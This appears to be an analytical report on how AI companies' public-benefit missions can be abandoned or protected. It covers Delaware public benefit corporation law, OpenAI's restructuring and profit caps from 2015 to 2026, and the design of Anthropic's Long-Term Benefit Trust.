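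Investors do not appear to have lost confidence in the Fed. *Warsh says inflation risks are down, vows price stability* (Curran and Saraiva, 2026) reports that Warsh said at the start of July that inflation expectations had "come down" over the previous four weeks, without saying which measures he was using. The latest figures then put inflation at 4.1%, about twice the Fed's 2% target, or 3.4% without food and energy. Two-year government bonds yielded about 4.15%, so anyone who expected inflation to stay at 4.1% would have expected to earn almost nothing after inflation. Investors therefore probably expected it to fall.

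It is unclear how much of this was due to the Fed's independence. Energy prices had plunged during peace talks between the United States and Iran, which would have lowered expected inflation whoever ran the central bank. Investors also had less information from Warsh, whom ABC News' *New Fed chair Warsh under pressure to clarify views on inflation* (2026) describes as saying much less about the economy than his predecessors. On 28 August, his hundredth day, he told the Jackson Hole conference that "we have work to do" on inflation, according to ABC News' *Fed's Warsh* (2026). At most, the episode shows that investors can keep trusting a central bank while a president tries to gain more control over it.

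### Could an AI company earn the same kind of trust?

Four things help people trust a central bank even though a government can repeal its independence. An AI company's mission has very little of any of them.

A central bank usually has a clear target. In 1997 the Bank of England's target was 2.5% inflation, and if it missed by more than a percentage point, its governor had to write the chancellor a public letter explaining why. Companies that promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity have no such number, so nobody can measure how far they have fallen short. They could set narrower targets, such as passing a named safety test before releasing a model, but a company might meet all of these and still neglect the wider mission.

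People can also check a central bank's results often, because statisticians outside the bank publish inflation figures every month. Stokey (2003) argues in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that reputations break down less often when the public can easily monitor the policy. AI companies publish safety tests, but they run many of them themselves and have considerable choice over what to disclose. A central bank also can't hide a loss of control over inflation for long, whereas the harm from an AI company neglecting its mission may take years to appear.

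When a government threatens its central bank's independence, financial markets react within minutes. Investors who expect more inflation sell government bonds, which raises the government's borrowing costs before it has gained anything. An AI company's share price would be a poor substitute for this check, because it may rise when the company drops its mission, which would reward the company for breaking its commitment.

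Of the features that protect a central bank's independence, companies come closest to sharing public repeal. A legislature must openly debate changes to a central bank's powers, which exposes the government to something like audience costs. A company's directors and stockholders can privately agree to change its charter, unless the company has committed to giving public notice first.

Even a company with all four would lack an unusual restraint that central banks face. In Barro and Gordon's formula, the government gains from inflation only if it surprises people, so it loses the benefit as soon as they stop trusting it. A company that makes more money by abandoning its mission keeps that money even if everyone expected the change.

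A corporate mission also lacks the coalition Posen describes. Lenders lose money when a central bank gives in to inflation, and they have the influence to defend its independence. But the people with the most influence over a company are often its stockholders, who stand to gain when it gives up its mission.

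## How can a Delaware company stop being a public benefit corporation?

In Delaware, stockholders with more than half the votes can end a company's status as a public benefit corporation, but only if its directors propose the change first. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, as are most large American corporations. A company that wants a firmer commitment has to write one into its charter.

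### What the statute requires

Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's General Corporation Law contain the rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 361 applies ordinary corporate law to PBCs except where the other sections differ, and section 368 confirms that these rules do not affect other companies.

Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit and to state in its heading that the company is a PBC. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as almost any good effect on people or interests other than the stockholders, or a reduction in a bad effect on them. Anthropic's stated benefit, quoted in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), is the responsible development and upkeep of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". No official checks whether a stated benefit is worthwhile or precise enough to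 test.

Section 363 used to set the vote required to become or stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). It now only bars certain nonprofits from merging with a PBC. Section 364 requires a PBC to state on its share certificates that it is one.

Section 365 requires directors to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the stated benefit, but does not set how much weight each should get. A director satisfies this duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares does not by itself make a director's decision self-interested, so directors can count as disinterested even if their shares would gain value when the company neglected its mission.

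Under section 366, the company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. Many other states require public annual reports and outside evaluations, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020), but in Delaware both are optional.

Section 367 lets stockholders sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a private company worth $50 billion, the plaintiffs would need $1 billion of stock. Delaware sets no minimum holding for ordinary suits on a company's behalf (Open Casebook, *Public Benefit Corporations*).

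The public cannot sue over the balancing duty, since under Section 365 directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. The people a mission is meant to protect must therefore rely on stockholders to enforce it.

### How the vote to leave fell to a majority

Delaware has had three sets of voting rules for PBCs:

| In force from | To become a PBC | To stop being one, or change its stated benefit |
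|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 90% of each class of shares, voting or not | Two-thirds of each class, voting or not |
| August 2015 | Two-thirds of all voting stock | Two-thirds of all voting stock |
| July 2020 | A majority of all voting stock | A majority of all voting stock |

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47*, which created PBCs in 2013, made it harder to become one than to stop being one. Cooley PubCo (2021) suggests that legislators may have worried that a PBC's board could favour the public at stockholders' expense. The act also gave stockholders who opposed becoming a PBC a right of appraisal, which let them ask a court to set a fair value for their shares and make the company pay it. Stockholders who had invested for the mission got no such right if a PBC amended its charter to drop that mission.

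Lawyers gave practical reasons for the 2015 change. Companies had found the 90% threshold very difficult to reach, according to Wolters Kluwer (2015). *Examining the 2015 Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Hering, DiVincenzo and Tyler, 2015) adds that the rule limited PBCs' ability to buy other Delaware companies with PBC stock, because those companies' stockholders would have ended up owning it.

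These reasons supported making it easier to become a PBC, but the legislature also made it easier to stop being one. The required vote stayed at two-thirds, but non-voting shares no longer counted and classes no longer voted separately. Under the 2013 text, a charity that owned just over a third of any one class could have kept the company a PBC, but from 2015 it needed just over a third of all the votes.

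The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) removed the special votes. According to the bill's official synopsis, which gives no reason for the change, the threshold fell from two-thirds to a majority both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the state's bar association proposed the amendments. The firm describes them as a way to make it easier to become a PBC, so easier exit looks more like a by-product than an aim.

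The number of PBCs grew faster afterwards. Figures in *Elimination of Statutory Barriers* (Stuhlmiller and Salem, 2021) imply that Delaware gained about 50 a month between January 2018 and October 2020, and about 130 a month from then until February 2021. The lower threshold can't explain all of the increase, because a new company can start as a PBC without a special vote.

Founders who rely on a statute to protect their mission run the risk that the legislature will change it. The 2020 act took effect at once and made no exception for existing PBCs. A company that became a PBC in 2016 might have told its staff that only a two-thirds vote could undo the decision. In 2020 the threshold fell to a bare majority without any action by the company, unless its own charter also required two-thirds.

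The majority rule still applied in 2026. It comes from section 242 of the General Corporation Law, which governs charter amendments. The board must adopt a resolution recommending the amendment, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. Directors can therefore block the change, but stockholders who want it can usually elect new directors. Unless the charter forbids it, stockholders with enough votes can approve an amendment in writing without a meeting, so a closely held company could drop its status in a day.

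### The other ways out

A company can delete the mission from its charter, which is the most obvious method, or use one of several others that Delaware law allows. By default, every method requires approval by the board and by a majority of the outstanding voting stock.

| Route | What happens to the mission |
|---|---|
| Amend the charter to end PBC status | The company carries on without it |
| Amend the stated benefit | The company is still a PBC, with a purpose that may be easier to satisfy |
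| Merge with a conventional company | Stockholders receive cash, or shares in a company with no mission |
| Convert into another kind of entity, or into a company of another state | The new legal documents and the new state's law decide |
| Sell substantially all the assets | The seller keeps the mission and the buyer gets the business |

Rewriting the stated benefit may be the easiest option to defend in public, because the company can still call itself a PBC. An AI developer that replaced "the long-term benefit of humanity" with "wider access to AI" would serve its mission by selling more of its product.

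Even the strict 2013 law left a gap for asset sales. Its two-thirds rule covered charter amendments and mergers, but a simple majority could approve the sale of the whole business to a conventional buyer. Directors can usually sell part of the business without a shareholder vote.

A company can move to another state without relocating anyone, by filing papers that turn it into, say, a Nevada corporation. Until 2022 Delaware required every stockholder to agree to such a conversion, and since then it has required only a majority. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court deferred to the directors of TripAdvisor, a conventional company, over their plan to move to Nevada, even though stockholders complained that the move would protect directors from lawsuits.

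### Writing a stronger lock into the charter

Section 102 lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does, whether from all the stockholders, one class of shares or the directors. Founders could require 85% of the votes to change the mission, or give a charity its own class of shares and require that class to consent to any change.

Under Section 242, a charter clause that requires a larger vote can be changed only by that larger vote, so stockholders with 60% of the votes can't lower an 85% threshold to 50% and then delete the mission. Section 242 also gives a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment that would harm the class's special rights, which makes it hard to take away a class veto without the class's agreement.

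The weak point of a mission lock is usually its wording. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware court let a merger go ahead without a separate vote of the preferred stockholders, although they would lose their existing shares. They could veto harmful changes to their rights, but the court held that the merger, rather than any charter amendment, had caused the harm. Nine years later, in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex*, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a similar veto because the charter extended it to changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A mission lock needs similar wording for every route in the table, including sales of assets.

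Even a well-drafted veto depends on who holds it. The holder can consent, perhaps in return for money. If the veto is attached to special shares, the charter may convert them into ordinary ones after a fixed date or when their owner sells them. If a charity holds the veto and the company can choose who runs the charity, it can choose people who will consent. Anthropic gives its trust a special class of shares, and the trust's strength depends on details like these.

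### Counting the votes

Suppose a company has 100 million votes. Investors hold 45 million, employees 25 million, the founders 22 million and a charitable foundation 8 million, in a class of its own. The directors propose to drop PBC status, and the vote goes like this:

| | For | Against | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 45 million | 0 | 0 |
| Employees | 5 million | 8 million | 12 million |
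| Founders | 15 million | 7 million | 0 |
| Foundation | 0 | 8 million | 0 |
| Total | 65 million | 23 million | 12 million |

Under the default rule, the proposal needs more than 50 million votes and passes easily. If the charter requires two-thirds of the outstanding votes, the proposal needs about 66.7 million and fails by less than 2 million. Almost 74% of the votes cast were in favour, but the threshold is a share of all outstanding votes, so the employees who didn't vote had the same effect as if they had voted no. If the charter requires a majority and the foundation's consent, the proposal fails because the foundation refuses, and it would fail even if everyone else had voted for it.

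The two-thirds rule and the veto differ more once the company raises money. Suppose it sells 20 million new voting shares to investors who also want to drop the mission. The proposal now has 85 million of 120 million votes, more than the 80 million it needs, so it passes even though nobody has changed their mind. Delaware courts can block a share issue whose main purpose is to swing a vote, but a growing company has an ordinary reason to sell shares. The foundation keeps its veto, which doesn't depend on its share of the total votes.

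A supermajority requirement is therefore weakest in the companies that need the most outside capital, including the leading AI developers. When founders promise that any change will need the approval of two-thirds of stockholders, most of the people who would vote on it haven't bought their shares yet.

### One company that joined and one that left

Veeva Systems, a life sciences software company, had been listed for more than seven years when it became a PBC. In September 2020, two months after Delaware lowered the threshold, it formed a board committee to consider converting, and shareholders voted the following January. Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of voting shareholders were in favour and that Veeva was the first publicly traded company to convert.

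Veeva would probably have succeeded under the two-thirds rule too, since with 99% support it would have needed a turnout of only about 67%. The original 90% rule would have required a turnout of about 91% in every class, which few listed companies could hope for.

The vote is weak evidence of sacrifice. Veeva's stated benefit is to "help make the industries it serves more productive" and to create good jobs, which a successful software company would hope to do anyway. Stockholders would be unlikely to approve the new status almost unanimously if they expected it to cost them much. ABC News still listed Veeva among the few publicly traded PBCs in November 2026, but nothing suggests that the company has had a strong reason to give up the status.

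Elon Musk founded his AI company, xAI, in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. Because it was a Nevada company, Delaware's rules never applied to it. Its aim was to have a positive effect on society and the environment, and Nevada law required it to publish a yearly report on that effect, as The Decoder explained at the time.

xAI dropped the status in May 2024 and made no announcement. The change was in the records of Nevada's secretary of state, where anyone could have found it, but it attracted little notice until the broadcaster CNBC reported it more than a year later. In May 2025 Fortune (2025) was still naming xAI as a public benefit corporation. So was Musk's own lawyer, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which adds that xAI had not produced the yearly reports while it had the status. The company merged with SpaceX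 in February 2026 and, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, changed its name that July.

When xAI made the change, Musk was suing OpenAI over whether it had abandoned its mission, so one might have expected reporters and opposing lawyers to watch xAI closely. If they missed the filing, a less prominent company has little to fear from public anger when it drops its mission. The missing reports may have been an earlier warning, though nobody seems to have acted on it.

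A private Delaware company could drop its public benefit status without announcing it, though it would have to file the amendment with the state. Federal securities rules require a listed company to send stockholders a public document before they vote on the change. Going public adds to the pressure on a company's mission but also makes the mission much harder to abandon in secret.

### Good faith in the legal sense

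Delaware directors already have a legal duty to act in good faith, but it does very little to protect a company's mission. In the leading case, *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), stockholders of the bank AmSouth sued its directors for not supervising employees, whose failure to report suspicious transactions had led to $50 million in fines and penalties. The Delaware Supreme Court held that good faith is part of a director's duty of loyalty, and that directors breach it through poor oversight only if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting problems, or set one up and consciously ignore it. AmSouth's directors won because they had set up a reasonable system, even though it failed.

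Bad faith in this sense means something like knowingly ignoring a duty. Directors who propose to repeal the mission by the proper procedure aren't doing that, since the law allows the proposal. If they told recruits a year earlier that the mission was permanent while privately planning to drop it, that would be bad faith in the everyday sense, and the company might face claims from people it misled. But *Stone* is about whether directors carry out the duties they have, and keeping a promise to preserve the mission forever isn't one of them.

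Directors who leave the mission in the charter and ignore it look more like those condemned in *Stone*, but they would probably not have to pay damages. A Delaware charter can protect directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365 of the PBC statute, failing to balance the three interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A court could still order the board to balance those interests.

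Before 2020, directors of a PBC had this protection only if the charter included it. Now they have it unless the charter removes it. Founders could remove it with a single sentence, which would leave directors personally liable if they knowingly neglected the mission. A sincere board would risk little by including that sentence, while an opportunist would have good reason to leave it out.

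## How have OpenAI's commitments on profit and control changed since 2015?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no stockholders. Ten years later, the charity held about a quarter of a company worth $500 billion. OpenAI's board made most of the changes in between and rarely needed outside permission. The main exception was a plan to end the charity's control of the business, which OpenAI dropped after talks with two state attorneys general who could have sued it.

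### The 2015 nonprofit

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. In their founding announcement, they said they wanted AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A nonprofit can earn money but has no owners to pay it to, so OpenAI had no stockholders to press its directors to drop the mission.

The mission also had a public official to protect it, which a PBC's mission lacks. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

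The founders expected donations to pay for the research. Musk put in $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argues that donations could never have covered the rising cost of computing. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

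### A promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Because OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

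The Charter has no amendment procedure, and OpenAI could rewrite it without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to building AGI. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the promise, but keeping it would be a very large sacrifice, because OpenAI would have to stop competing just when AGI seemed within reach.

The Charter's promise to step aside for a safer competitor gained some outside support in October 2025, when Delaware and California made the Charter's principles part of their terms for letting OpenAI restructure. Six months later, OpenAI published new principles that left the promise out, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer keep it. That report may go too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 and leaving a promise out of a new document does not cancel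 an agreement with a state. But the promise would be hard to enforce because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

### A limit on profits

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board would control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and the nonprofit would own anything above it. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

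To protect its mission, OpenAI had investors agree in writing that the Charter came before their returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the new company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI described itself as committed to its mission "legally and personally", but warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The profit cap was therefore a revocable means to an end, as a careful investor or employee would have known. Four years later, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI gave the cap a larger role, saying it existed "so that we aren't incentivized to attempt to capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

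The nonprofit's board made the 2019 change itself. OpenAI's lawyers say the company announced it publicly and reported it to California's attorney general, but the report they cite dates from November 2020, more than a year and a half later.

### What the cap allowed

A cap of 100 times would limit the return on a $1 billion investment to $100 billion. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, but Fortune (2019) reported that it was not in the first round and that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI negotiated those caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now", according to Stein-Perlman's *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. A cap of 6 times, for example, would limit the return on $1 billion to $6 billion.

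In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change under which the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After *n* years of growth, the cap for first-round investors would be:

cap = 100 × 1.2ⁿ

| Years of growth | Cap | Most that $1 billion could return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | $100 billion |
| 5 | 249 times | $249 billion |
| 10 | 619 times | $619 billion |
| 20 | 3,834 times | $3.8 trillion |

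The cap would double about every four years. Someone who invested in 2019 and took their money out in 2045 would reach the fixed cap by earning 19% a year, which a very successful company might manage, but would have to earn 37% a year to reach the growing cap. OpenAI could still call itself a capped-profit company, but the cap would probably never have limited the returns of investors who were willing to wait.

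The nonprofit lost from this change because it owned everything above the cap. Its board controlled the company that changed the rule, and there is no sign that the change needed outside approval. OpenAI has never published the full terms of the caps, so the public could not have objected in time.

### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board was entitled to do this. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company but had no seat on the board, and neither investors nor staff had a vote.

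Altman returned four days later. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Investors also pressed the board hard, and Reuters reported that some were considering suing it. Most of the directors who had removed Altman then left the board, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

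OpenAI's directors could legally have refused to take Sam Altman back. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no employees and had no power over the research they continued there. Formal control of an AI company gives a board much less power if it can't replace the people who do the work.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether profit can defeat a safety mission. An independent review found that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns. People also dispute why the staff rebelled. Groups that petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 pointed to the employees' financial stakes. OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was "zero support" for that claim and that the staff were loyal to the mission. Many employees may have had both motives, and the board would have been in the same position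 whichever was stronger.

OpenAI says its governance improved afterward. Within months it had added five independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline, but none of these would make it easier for a board to withstand a mass resignation.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire staff to "pursue charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, points out that the plan would have left the nonprofit with no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder.

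OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise more money. Its lawyers say that many potential investors had turned it down because its shares were hard to understand, and that those who did invest did so on the condition that it restructure soon. They argue that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 after hearing of OpenAI's plans, and hired her own financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. On 5 May 2025, in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Altman told employees that the nonprofit had always controlled the for-profit company and that this "will not change."

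Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta it was "just not true" that the company proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. Their denial was accurate by then, but they were answering a petition from 9 April, when the December plan was still in place.

OpenAI ended the profit caps in the same announcement. Altman wrote that they had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is a reasonable answer to one argument for the caps, since competition makes a single company less likely to collect an enormous windfall and need to share it. But it doesn't address OpenAI's other argument, that unlimited profits might tempt it to release something dangerous, and competition probably makes that temptation stronger.

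### The terms the attorneys general set

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Microsoft also had to agree to the new arrangement. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services.

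Neither state formally approved the deal. Jennings stated that she did not object, on certain conditions, and California signed a contract with OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025). The table gives the contract's most important terms and their limits.

| Term | Limit |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | This lasts only while the Foundation holds its special Class N shares, which its board may give up |
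| The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell the business | The Foundation's board can give that approval |
| On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission | On other matters, they balance the mission against profit |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model | OpenAI has not published the document that defines the committee's powers |
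| The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission | This is a warning, and gives the attorney general no veto |
| The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing | A future attorney general could consent |

The Foundation's board can therefore undo most of this alone, in about three weeks. But an attorney general who thinks the directors are betraying the charity can use those three weeks of notice to go to court. The memorandum does not list giving up the Class N shares among the steps that require notice, though that would probably count as a change of control.

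The Foundation can remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found that the certificate of incorporation also lets stockholders do so by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Because the Foundation holds 26%, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for removal to succeed without the Foundation's support. If new share issues cut its stake to 20%, that would fall to about 83%.

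### Did the Foundation gain or lose?

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, that both have the same mission, and that the Foundation is now one of the best-funded charities ever. It has committed $25 billion to medical research and to protecting society against AI's risks. Reports in 2023 put the nonprofit's stake at only about 2%.

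But the nonprofit had also owned every dollar above the caps. Whether it made a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI will eventually earn and how high the caps were. Suppose, for illustration, that they added up to $1 trillion. Leaving aside the 2% stake, the nonprofit would receive:

| Total the company pays out | Under the fixed caps | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
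| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the old arrangement becomes better for the nonprofit once payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion. The Foundation gave up the caps, which would have brought it more money if OpenAI were extraordinarily successful.

If all the caps grew by 20% a year under the 2023 rule change, their $1 trillion total would exceed $5 trillion after nine years, and the nonprofit would then get nothing above the caps from a $5 trillion payout. So the 2025 deal may look generous partly because OpenAI had already weakened the arrangement that the deal replaced.

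The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI calls this a way to link the charity's resources to the company's growth. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it will make the Foundation favour speed over caution. The concern seems justified. OpenAI once defended its profit caps as a way to avoid that incentive, and the Foundation, which can now halt a dangerous release, stands to gain if the share price rises that much.

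Critics also regret the loss of OpenAI's promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI itself. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, which left the nonprofit free to keep it off the market, but that exclusion has ended.

### Who controls OpenAI now?

In October 2025 every director of the OpenAI Foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". California gave OpenAI a year to have a second director serve only the Foundation, and in September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked for the US government. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, counts two Foundation-only directors out of 11 and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent.

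The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's veto over changes to the company's mission, because nine of the 11 people whose approval the company needs will also be its own directors. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have, but says that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

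Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control is "illusory" because the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the business. The board did try to impose its choice of chief executive in 2023, but failed. Since then, outsiders have been unable to see whether the Safety and Security Committee has used its powers. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, or someone he designates, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to intervene to stop a release.

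The attorneys general have continued to monitor OpenAI. In 2026, California sued both the Foundation and the company over a July security incident. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, a duty to use donated money for its stated purpose. California refused to let him sue in the state's name, so he had to rely on his own claims as a donor.

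On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI violated its nonprofit structure, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

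The jurors decided when Musk should have sued, not whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt, who had also signed the 2025 letter to California, overstated the verdict when he said, according to the Daily Journal, that the jury had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts".

The case shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a mission that a company changes in stages. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, took billions from Microsoft over the following years, and in 2024 proposed ending nonprofit control. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have replied that the nonprofit was still in charge and that profits were capped. A donor who waited until the change was unmistakable might have missed the deadline to sue.

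### The word "safely"

The mission statement in OpenAI's nonprofit tax filing for 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Willison (2026) shows in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that OpenAI cut this to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" in its filing for 2024. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, drew attention to the loss of "safely".

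The change probably has little legal effect. The new wording closely follows the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter, which never contained the deleted word. The agreement with California also left the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the deletion was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

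The other deleted phrase, which described OpenAI as unconstrained by a need for financial return, reflects a bigger change. OpenAI's own lawyers said that investors had made their money conditional on a new structure, so the company could hardly keep describing itself that way.

### The approach to the stock market

OpenAI confidentially filed for a public offering in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said in early November that he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) also reports that OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation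 that could exceed $1.4 trillion. OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December.

Going public would give OpenAI many more stockholders with no attachment to its mission. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to get a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. He and Idan Reiter argue in a paper that the directors who fired Altman ended up harming the cause they meant to protect.

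### When did OpenAI need someone else's consent?

| Change | Whose agreement OpenAI needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | None outside OpenAI, though investors had to accept the terms | The board's plan went ahead |
| Growing cap, reported in 2023 | None that anyone has reported | The cap became much weaker |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | None in law, but the company needed its staff | The board reversed its decision |
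| End of nonprofit control, proposed in 2024 | The attorneys general could sue to stop it | OpenAI dropped the plan |
| End of the caps, 2025 | Microsoft had to agree, and the attorneys general could object | The caps ended |
| New principles, 2026 | None | OpenAI left out the promise to assist a rival |

The attorneys general very probably changed the outcome on control. Jennings says OpenAI altered its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two offices, and Taylor says OpenAI made several changes because of discussions with them. The critics agree, and it is unusual for a company, its regulators and its opponents to give the same account.

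Pressure from Musk was another influence. He was suing, and in February 2025 he had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. A Foundation that appoints every director protects the mission, but also protects the current leadership from Musk or any other buyer. OpenAI may therefore have found this concession easier to make than it looked.

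No one defended the profit caps in the same way. Investors wanted them gone, and the attorneys general asked whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price for giving them up but didn't insist on keeping them. Requiring outsiders' consent helped the mission only when those outsiders had both the power to stop OpenAI and a reason to use it for the mission. Investors had just as much power because OpenAI needed their money, and they used it to remove a limit on their own profits.

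## Who can override Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the company's directors. Stockholders can reportedly abolish it, but only with 85% of the votes. The company's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so if those votes count towards the 85%, abolishing the trust would need votes from both founders and other stockholders. Challenging one of the trust's directors is easier, because a board committee can reject the trust's choice for one seat and let employees decide.

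### The 2023 design

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain the arrangement they drafted as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that laws did not yet restrain AI companies as they do companies building other powerful technologies. They also believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led commercially, which meant raising a lot of money from investors.

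Stockholders normally elect a public benefit corporation's directors and can replace them. The trust changes who elects them. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this is meant, for example, to ensure that the company's leaders have reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

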